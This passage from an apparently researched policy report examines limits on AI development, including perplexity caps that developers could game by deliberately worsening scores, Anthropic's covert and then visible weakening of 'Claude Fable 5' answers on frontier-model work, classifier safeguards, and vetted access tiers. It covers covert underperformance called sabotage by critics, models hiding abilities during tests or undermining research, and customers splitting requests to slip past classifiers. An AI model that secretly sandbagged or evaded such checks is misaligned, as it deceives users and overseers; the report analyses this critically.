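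Scores from different companies are hard to compare, too. If two models assign the same probability to a sentence, for a total loss of 12, but one divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would also need a shared test text, because each currently measures loss on its own code.

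### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. The reply's test for loss is whether a limit based on it would help prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and it gives three reasons why loss alone would not be enough.

The measure leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

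| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which is more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

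OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of those improvements. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would affect OpenAI more now than it would have then.

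Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the score. Under a cap they would want a worse score, which is much easier to produce than a better one. If a developer reserved 10% of a model's probability for meaningless symbols that never appear in the test, every correct token would receive 90% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That increase is almost four times the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the developer could reverse it with a line of code.

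Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a more extreme example. A model that never produces the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little more to recover hidden abilities. Auditors would find it harder to judge an honest change in method, such as training models to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen their scores on ordinary next-token prediction.

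The remaining objection concerns incentives. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, says that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A perplexity limit would also still allow a developer to train an agent in the simulated companies described earlier, and that training is what would teach it to run a business.

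Kaplan would combine loss with three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual concerns but harder to reduce to one number that rival companies would accept. A company could also try to hide some of a model's abilities during a capability test.

Larsen and colleagues share most of these criticisms but still support a perplexity limit. They think it would slow progress, and that companies could amend it once they had accepted the principle of a shared limit. They would want an independent party to decide disputes. Their largest reservations are that post-training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, and that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If those methods became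 twice as efficient each year, a company that abandoned the limit after two years could immediately get four times as much from the same chips. Anyone who stole the methods would get the same advantage without ever having observed the limit.

Perplexity has one advantage over thresholds on training compute, which is that it reflects improvements in method as well as larger training runs. This matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

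Perplexity is nearly useless for judging an individual order, though. The coding assistant and the company-running agent could use the same pretrained model and so have identical scores. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, similarly argues that perplexity does not show what an agent will do once it has access to outside software. The joined services would also pass if each used a model within the limit, and no meaningful single perplexity can be calculated for the whole set.

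### Agents assembled from permitted parts

Only a behavioral test of agency detects the joined services in their basic form, and only if someone tests them together. This gap would matter less if joined services worked badly. They might, because a chain of separate services may pass along a mistake that a single general agent can notice and change its plan to correct.

A simple program can make up much of this difference. Suppose a month of business takes 50 service calls, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. If one failure ruins the month, the chance of a good month is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the program checks each answer and repeats a failed call once, that chance rises to 88%, because each step now succeeds 99.75% of the time. This assumes that the program recognises every failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Real failures are often harder to detect and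 tend to recur for the same reason, so the improvement would usually be smaller. But the program still supplies much of what Boddy and Joseph call goal persistence, and it contains no AI.

A regulator could respond by defining the banned product according to what the whole arrangement does. The rule might cover any combination of AI systems, however many models it contains, that spends money, signs contracts and hires people for more than a week without a person's approval. This would cover the company-running agent and the joined services but not the coding assistant. Requiring all three activities would also exempt the automatic reordering and trading programs that businesses have used for years. Owners could evade the rule by having someone approve a long list of decisions once a week without reading it, so the regulator would have to specify what counts as approval.

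A customer who splits the order, as in the earlier example, is a harder problem because the provider never sees the whole arrangement. Requests for a bookkeeping service and an advertising service are both ordinary, and the customer writes the fifty-line program without the provider's help. Anthropic's rule in Claude Fable 5 against helping customers develop frontier models would not apply either, because neither request involves a frontier model. A bank or an advertising platform might notice that no person seems to be responsible for the account, but neither helped build the system, so a limit that binds only automated AI development services would not require them to act.

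## Claude Fable 5 and the blocking of requests to build frontier models

Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, helps customers with most AI projects, but Anthropic restricts its help with the large-scale engineering behind frontier models. At first, Anthropic weakened the model's answers to such requests without telling users. Within two days, after a public outcry, it replaced this restriction with one that users can see.

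Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's safety document for the two models, the *System Card* (2026), describes Fable 5's extra safeguards, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development.

### The hidden version of 9 June

Under the original rule, Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier development, but less well than it could have. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quoted the original wording in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's examples of how it might weaken an answer were prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

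Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to give only general advice. Steering vectors work like Boddy and Joseph's agency slider, but here they would be used to make the model worse at one kind of work. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a provider can turn the extra parameters on for only some requests.

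Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* adds that they would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been heavy. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, the measures would have weakened responses to at least 30% of their requests. The real share may have been much lower, because AI developers probably use the model far more than the average customer does.

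Anthropic justified the limit on safety grounds. It was worried about the overall pace of AI development, though unsure how serious the risk was. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms mainly restrain customers who follow them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break them.

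According to the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic hid the limit because users can probe a visible safeguard, and making one robust enough takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. This reasoning has some merit, because a customer who gets a plausible but mediocre answer learns much less than one who sees a block and knows to try another wording.

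Anthropic had announced the hidden measures in a public document, which weakens the argument. A well-funded rival could give the same job to several models, run the resulting code and compare the results. A small company usually can't afford to do that for every answer, so the secrecy would probably have harmed honest customers more than it harmed the companies Anthropic was worried about.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the problem from the position of one such customer, who runs a small travel app and trained two of its AI components, including the one that sorts search results. If Claude gave bad advice about these, Ready would not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had applied. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned. Dean Ball,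 a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Anthropic had described the measure as limiting the model's effectiveness, which is milder than planting errors, but a user would have had trouble telling the two apart.

The secrecy also conflicted with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic considers the risk that Claude, while working for another large AI developer, might undermine that developer's research. It thinks this is unlikely, partly because it has found no sign that Claude has consistent goals of that kind, and partly because its terms and safeguards discourage frontier developers from using Fable 5 for important research. If it did happen, Anthropic would expect the other developer to notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". A safeguard that deliberately gave poor answers without explanation would have made that warning sign much less useful,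 because the developer could not have told whether the model was misbehaving or restricted.

Changing how a model reasons while it works also had side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. It then tracked outward signs and internal measurements of distress, and found no increase in the version it released. Whether a language model can suffer is an open question, but the reasoning failures alone show that a measure meant to lower quality on one subject can disrupt a model in ways its developer did not intend.

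Anthropic also interviewed Claude models about the safeguards. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before the launch. Mythos 5 later preferred the visible version, with some reservations. This is weak evidence of a real preference, since Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value.

### The visible replacement and the later models

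By 10 June Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June, with a changelog that records the replacement.

In the new version, a classifier flags the request and Fable 5 does not answer it. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes instead to the company's most recent Opus model, which was then Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Customers whose programs call the model directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

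A fallback restricts customers less than a refusal does. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In a June 2026 rerun, Mythos 5 made training about 70 times as fast on average, compared with about 33 times for Opus 4.8 and 51 times for Opus 4.7, an older model also released to the public. Opus 4.8 did badly mainly because it usually stopped after one round of improvements, so a customer who told it to continue might recover some of the difference. The test suggests that a blocked customer loses the best available help but keeps much of the rest, although training a small model on one processor is very different from training a frontier model on thousands of chips.

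The change addressed the complaint about secrecy. Lambert had asked on the first day why Anthropic did not simply use a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic then did roughly that. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but the restriction itself legitimate. Willison was glad the invisible part was gone but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

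A US export order interrupted access to Fable 5 in June, but the model was back by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. In October, its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still listed "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that either model might block.

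It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the limit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and does not mention frontier development alongside them. This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic removed the limit, because the limit applied to Fable 5.1 and the summary in that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples.

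Some later coverage is out of date. On 27 November, more than five months after the change, EconoTimes said that the measures were still hidden and that Anthropic does not notify users. The article cites the system card of 9 June, which Anthropic revised two days later.

### A limit on frontier models that leaves agents alone

The revised system card lists pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design as examples of restricted work. Pretraining pipelines are the software that prepares text, feeds it to a model and manages the training run. Distributed training infrastructure divides one run among thousands of chips and synchronizes them. Accelerator design is the design of AI chips. By October Anthropic had dropped pretraining pipelines from its examples and added writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. Since both lists contain only examples, the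 change doesn't show that Fable 5 now helps with pretraining a frontier model.

These limits concern building very large models. A customer's request to "build me an agent that runs any business" doesn't require building one, because the service can fill the order without pretraining a new model. Anthropic says its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development. It also publishes Fable 5's results on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, as a measure of professional skill.

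The limit can therefore treat a bounded service more strictly than a general agent. An optimiser that speeds up kernels has almost no freedom of action, but a customer who asks for help with kernels on the wrong kind of chip may be blocked. The limit does not cover an agent that runs a company and has a bank account. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated worry about rival developers and the pace of progress. The limit also has some indirect effect on agents, because a better frontier model improves every agent built on it. But preventing unapproved general agents would require a different rule.

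It can be hard to tell from the subject of a request whether it is meant for building a frontier model. Much of the code that divides training among 64 chips also works for 64,000 with different settings, and the request may not mention the number of chips. A university group and a large AI company can therefore ask nearly identical questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fears that the restrictions would hold back academic research.

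What counts as frontier work also changes over time. Ready points out that CLIP, a model that connects images with text, was frontier research five years earlier, and a travel startup now adapts it for its own use. If Anthropic left its definition of frontier work unchanged for several years, the classifier would gradually start to block ordinary product development.

### Trained refusals and outside classifiers

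A provider can limit what a model does by training it to refuse certain requests or by placing safeguards, such as a classifier, around it. In the first approach, developers reward the model during post-training for declining those requests, which changes its parameters to make refusal likely. A classifier leaves the parameters unchanged. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the difference in what they will do comes from the safeguards around them.

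When a model is trained to refuse certain requests, the full model interprets each request. It can take account of the whole conversation, ask what a project is for, or help with one part and decline another. But it has only the conversation to go on, so it cannot independently check a customer's explanation or see what the same person asked from another account. The refusal remains in the weights if somebody steals them, though a thief with enough skill can train it away. Changing the rule requires more training, which may also change the model's behavior on related subjects.

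A classifier is easier to change, since the provider can update it in an afternoon or switch it off for an approved customer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Anthropic's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests and harmful outputs. They must be small to check every request without much delay, so they generally understand less than the model they protect. They also offer no protection once somebody runs the model's weights on other machines.

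For cybersecurity, Anthropic checks requests in two stages, and the limit on frontier development may work in a similar way. A probe first reads the model's internal activations on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps determine whether to block the conversation. This saves computing power because the second model, which needs more of it than the probe, checks only a small part of the traffic. However, the second model never receives what the probe misses. If the probe catches 95% of forbidden requests and the second model catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

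A model's activations can reveal more than the customer's words. A probe may detect that a vaguely worded question is about chip design if the model has worked that out, but the activations contain no such clue if the question would look the same in an ordinary project.

Anthropic's checks cover everything Fable 5 reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, as well as the latest message. This helps when a customer types only "fix this" but attaches the code of a large training system. However, a harmless question can also trigger a block because of a document the user did not write. Trained refusals and classifiers cannot account for how many chips the customer owns, or what the customer will do with the answer, unless the provider adds information from outside the conversation.

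Such a limit could hurt safety researchers, among others. Anthropic tested for this by giving the models single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused least often, Fable 5 refused slightly more often, and the earlier Claude models in the test refused more often than both. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, the small gap between them probably comes from Fable 5's external safeguards.

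The result is encouraging for short, clearly labelled requests, but it is weaker evidence about a researcher who spends weeks training experimental models. A count of refusals would also have missed the hidden version, which weakened answers without refusing. The changelog lists no repeat of the test after Anthropic switched to visible blocks.

### How many flags are correct

If 0.03% of requests trigger the safeguard, the classifier flags 300 in every million. If it catches 90% of forbidden requests, the number of correct flags depends on how common those requests are.

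| In a million requests | If forbidden work is rare | If it is more common |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 10 | 200 |
| Forbidden requests caught | 9 | 180 |
| Forbidden requests missed | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 291 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 60% |

These numbers are assumptions, apart from the 300 flags, but the relationship holds in general. If *b* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of all requests that it flags, then

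share of flags that are correct = *b* × *r* / *f*.

An outsider who knows only *f* cannot tell a safeguard that mostly stops rival AI developers from one that mostly inconveniences students.

A classifier can have a low false-positive rate even when most of its flags are wrong. If all 300 flags were wrong, the classifier would still have wrongly flagged only 0.03% of harmless requests, far below the 1% in the earlier example of screening orders. Anthropic says that frontier development is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which could be true even in the first column, where 97% of the flags are wrong.

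Anthropic could find out which column is closer to the truth by having people review a random sample of flags. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 3 correct flags in the first case and 60 in the second. Missed requests are much harder to count. In the second case, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing a missed one, so the company would have to send test requests and see how many got through.

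The 0.03% estimate also applies to the hidden version. When Anthropic announced the change, it warned that users might see more false positives. If the visible classifier flagged 900 requests in a million and still caught 180 forbidden ones, the share of correct flags would fall from 60% to 20%. Anthropic can narrow a classifier after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives.

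How many mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. With a visible fallback, a wrongly flagged customer gets a weaker answer and knows why. If the fallback is hidden, the customer might build a product on a poor answer without ever learning that a better one existed. A visible limit might be tolerable even if most of its flags were wrong, but a hidden one with the same error rate would be very hard to defend.

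### Splitting work into ordinary parts

A system for training a frontier model includes a lot of ordinary software for storing files, moving data between machines, recovering from crashes and drawing charts. A classifier that receives a request for only one of these parts may have nothing to flag, and it would be wrong to flag most such requests because they usually come from people with no interest in frontier models.

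A classifier can catch 90% of forbidden requests and still stop far fewer than 90% of forbidden projects. Suppose a project takes 100 requests, of which 10 are recognisably about frontier training, and the classifier catches 9 of them. Fable 5 still does the other 91, and the customer's engineers do the 9 blocked ones themselves or with a weaker model. Those 9 may well be the hardest, so the limit could still cause a serious delay.

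When a customer splits a project into separate requests, the model gives worse advice about each part because it has no information about the rest of the system, and somebody has to make the parts fit together. This is a bigger handicap now that AI agents do long jobs on their own. An agent that works on the whole system has to read all of it, and Anthropic's checks cover what it reads, so a customer who keeps the purpose out of every request loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

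A provider can find some projects that are split across many requests by looking at accounts instead of single requests. If a customer sends 500 requests and each has a 2% chance of being flagged, the account will get about 10 flags. At an average rate of 0.03%, an ordinary customer with 500 requests would rarely get one. The provider would have to compare rates rather than counts, since a big company that sends 50,000 harmless requests would get about 15 flags. This comparison is much less useful if the customer spreads the work over several accounts or providers.

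Visible blocks also let customers see which requests fail. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for many blocked requests in this category even when the model has produced no output. At the June price of $10 per million input tokens, a request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents, so a thousand attempts would cost $20, which is negligible for an AI company. The charge also falls on people whom the classifier flags by mistake. Closing the accounts of persistent offenders would probably deter more of them.

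### Competition and Anthropic's own use

Making the safeguard visible did not address the complaint that Anthropic was protecting its business. Ball wrote that the original policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. The timing made the complaint more plausible, since Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public little more than a week before the release. Understanding AI inferred from the policy that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

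The LessWrong review replies that Anthropic has legitimate reasons, whether safety, competition or both, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable or Mythos. This is a reasonable defence of a company's right to choose what it sells, and even Lambert, one of the harshest critics, accepts that Anthropic is within its rights. But the motive matters if people are to treat the safeguard as a model for wider rules. A company that limits rivals for commercial reasons will tend to restrict the work its competitors do, which may not be the most dangerous work.

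Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limits would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. This seems exaggerated as a criticism of the rule on frontier development, because that rule covers engineering very large language models, which little medical research requires. It is fairer as a criticism of Fable 5's safeguards as a whole, since Anthropic advised professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1 for their work.

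Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while denying that help to others, so the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. The facts support the first part of this objection. Anthropic reports that it used Mythos 5 extensively in its daily work before the release, and the rules for Fable 5's customers do not apply to the company's own researchers.

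In June Anthropic could argue that AI's help was modest. It judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers, and it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. That argument weakened in October, when METR tentatively estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If the concern is the overall pace of development, the exemption now covers one of the largest contributors to it.

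The exemption is easier to defend as a way to keep dangerous capabilities with a careful developer. If Anthropic's safeguards are better than its rivals', slowing the rivals reduces risk, and a larger lead gives Anthropic more room to delay a release when a test goes badly. This argument assumes that Anthropic is right about its own safeguards and that it will use its lead to be cautious instead of getting further ahead. Lambert doubts that one private company can keep control of a technology this powerful and thinks an open ecosystem would be safer.

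Anthropic could make its safety reason more convincing by judging each developer on its safeguards. Its stated concern is companies that lack adequate safeguards, but the classifier blocks requests based on the subject of the work, so it treats a developer with excellent safeguards the same as a reckless one. In cybersecurity and the life sciences, Anthropic already lets organisations apply for access with fewer restrictions. Doing the same for AI developers would require Anthropic to judge its competitors' safety practices, and few competitors would want to show it their research.

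## Vetted customers and access tiers for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6

Access tiers use information about who the customer is, which a classifier usually lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both lift some restrictions for vetted customers in computer security and biology, where the same knowledge can help attackers and defenders. These tiers are a working example of how a provider could vet the customers of an automated AI development service, although neither company designed them to control what customers build with AI.

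### How Anthropic vets security professionals

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability. On 2 June it admitted 150 more, for a total of about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new members came from 15 countries and from industries such as power and healthcare, and that Anthropic declined to name them. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

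Mythos 5 replaced the preview a week later, but the US export order in June soon interrupted access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 American companies and institutions, though it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, and the company was working with the government to admit more in the US and abroad.

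Anthropic also ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on some of its other models for vetted professionals. In October it reorganised this programme into three access tiers and added Mythos to all of them, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
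|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they do.

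Red Team Access requires evidence of competence too. A testing firm can supply a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software vulnerability. A small firm with neither can show that it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has a recent report or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. An organisation seeking Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test critical systems and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

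Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. But for background checks and control of staff devices, it accepts the applicant's own statement, which a dishonest firm could easily make.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, but Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Under that version, Anthropic may turn an organisation away if its main business is not defensive, if Anthropic cannot confirm who it is, or if a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This caution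 is relevant to a limit on AI development because governments are among the most likely buyers of powerful agents.

A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. People who think Anthropic wrongly banned their accounts can send an appeal form to its safeguards team. Anthropic therefore writes the rules, applies them and hears the appeals, except in the top tier, where the government takes part in the decision.

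### Access for biologists

Fable blocks most professional biology requests, including those involving virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic says the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that capable attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Growing a pathogen, for instance, is a normal step in making a live vaccine. A classifier given only the request can do little to distinguish legitimate work from dangerous work, so information about the customer is especially useful.

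Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic built the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. OpenAI has a similar program for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, among other things.

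Both companies can rely on checks that others have already done. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal to adapt banks' identity checks to biology, points out that research institutions already vet their scientists through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. A provider that accepts an institution's word benefits from this vetting with little extra work, and can hold the institution responsible if a scientist misuses the model.

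### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI already had a tier for vetted security researchers, who could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. For the June preview of GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI restricted access to the whole model, including for customers with no interest in hacking or biology.

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked for the restriction. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reports that Sam Altman told staff that agreeing was the quickest way to a wide release.

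The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 partners. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as approved by the US government. OpenAI instead called them trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". The public statements do not make clear whether OpenAI chose the partners and then reported their names, or whether officials could strike names off the list, which would have given them a veto over who could use a commercial product.

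*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI also did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. An excluded company therefore could not compare itself with those admitted or work out what evidence might have changed the decision. An appeal would probably have been pointless anyway, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first leading US model that the government had cleared for release through such a process.

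OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the order that had forced Anthropic to take its models offline earlier that month. But that order against its main rival gave OpenAI a strong reason to volunteer. OpenAI also said that the step was temporary and that it did not want government control of access to become normal.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company still reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities for trusted defenders, even after the general release. For everyone else, the safeguards on the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

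The GPT-5.6 preview and Anthropic's programme therefore served different purposes. The preview gave officials and a few partners thirteen days to test the model before its public release, which might be enough to find a serious fault in the safeguards. It could delay what a customer built by that long, but not prevent it. Anthropic's tiers have no end date, so they can keep a capability from unapproved customers for as long as rival models lack it.

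### What a credential proves about an AI developer

The published access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI cover security and the life sciences, not AI research. Each of Anthropic's two programmes changes the safeguards in only one field, so a verified security firm gets no exemption from a restriction on frontier AI development, even if it has an excellent safety record. OpenAI's risk framework has a category for AI self-improvement, but GPT-5.6 fell below the "High" threshold in that category, although it reached the threshold in cybersecurity and biology.

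A provider could fairly easily extend the forms and identity checks used for biology and cybersecurity to AI development, but it would have much more trouble deciding what evidence to ask for. A person who wants to handle dangerous pathogens normally works in a laboratory with a safety committee, and a penetration tester has clients who have given permission. By contrast, almost any software firm may legitimately build an agent without anyone's permission.

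Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 intends to misuse the service. In biology, 90% of honest applicants can show that a recognised laboratory employs them, but only 5% of dishonest ones can. If the provider admits everyone with this credential, about one approved customer in 18,000 is dishonest. Suppose instead that an AI development service asks for proof of a registered software business, which 90% of honest applicants have and 80% of dishonest ones can obtain. About one approved customer in 1,125 is then dishonest, hardly better than the one in 1,000 if the service admitted everyone.

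If *h* is the share of honest applicants who have a credential and *d* is the share of dishonest applicants who have it, requiring the credential multiplies the odds that an accepted applicant is dishonest by *d*/*h*. That ratio is about 0.06 in the biology example and 0.89 in the software example. A more demanding form helps only if it requires something that is harder for dishonest applicants to produce than for honest ones.

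Vetting would work better for frontier training than for agents. Few companies can train a frontier model, and they are large and well known, so a provider could spend weeks on each application. It could ask for test results, security audits and a named person who can stop a training run. But these applicants are also the provider's competitors. For agents, the provider would have to vet a large part of the software industry, and most applicants would have no safety record to examine.

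One solution is to approve the product instead of the customer. Anthropic already does this for verified security firms that want to sell services using its models. By default, approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, and each service for outside customers needs a separate application. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers give the model instructions.

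A similar rule could cover agents. A customer who wants an agent that can run any business could instead get the accounts, advertisements and supplier contracts from a managed service whose staff check each one. The service would need another approval before giving the customer an agent that takes their instructions directly and acts without review. This rule depends on who gives the instructions and who checks the results. A reviewer can establish both more easily than whether a system is a "general agent".

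If each review took four hours and a reviewer worked 1,800 hours a year, a million applications would need about 2,200 reviewers. That is a large department, but a big company might be able to afford it. Anthropic aims to decide on a service or product in about a week, a wait many software firms could tolerate.

The rule has a serious gap, though, because Anthropic's separate approval applies only to work for outside customers. Someone who orders an agent to run their own company would be using it internally, so they wouldn't need that approval. A version for AI development would have to require approval for internal agents too, at least those that can spend money or hire people. It would then also cover ordinary firms that only want to automate their own offices.

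### Monitoring after approval

*Know Your Scientist* proposes verifying the identities of researchers and institutions, screening the model's outputs, and analyzing each user's behavior over time. It argues that identity checks alone miss gradual misuse, and that monitoring without verified identities may detect misuse but cannot show who is responsible.

For AI development, the record of a customer's work over time is probably more valuable than the identity check. The record helps the provider notice when a customer has split an order into pieces, and the verified identity makes it harder to spread those pieces over several accounts. The record also makes it easier to approve unusual work, since a safety researcher with two years of published experiments has a history that a new customer lacks.

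Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, and by default people review the flags that its automated systems raise. It makes exceptions for some customers with strict privacy needs, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control. The customer, rather than Anthropic, would then carry out any human review by default.

This is a reasonable way to catch an employee who misuses the company's account, but it is nearly useless if the company's owner ordered the forbidden agent, because the owner would be reviewing their own order. To enforce a development limit, a provider would need automatic alerts that the customer could not dismiss, or an independent reviewer bound to keep the customer's secrets.

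### False accounts and resold access

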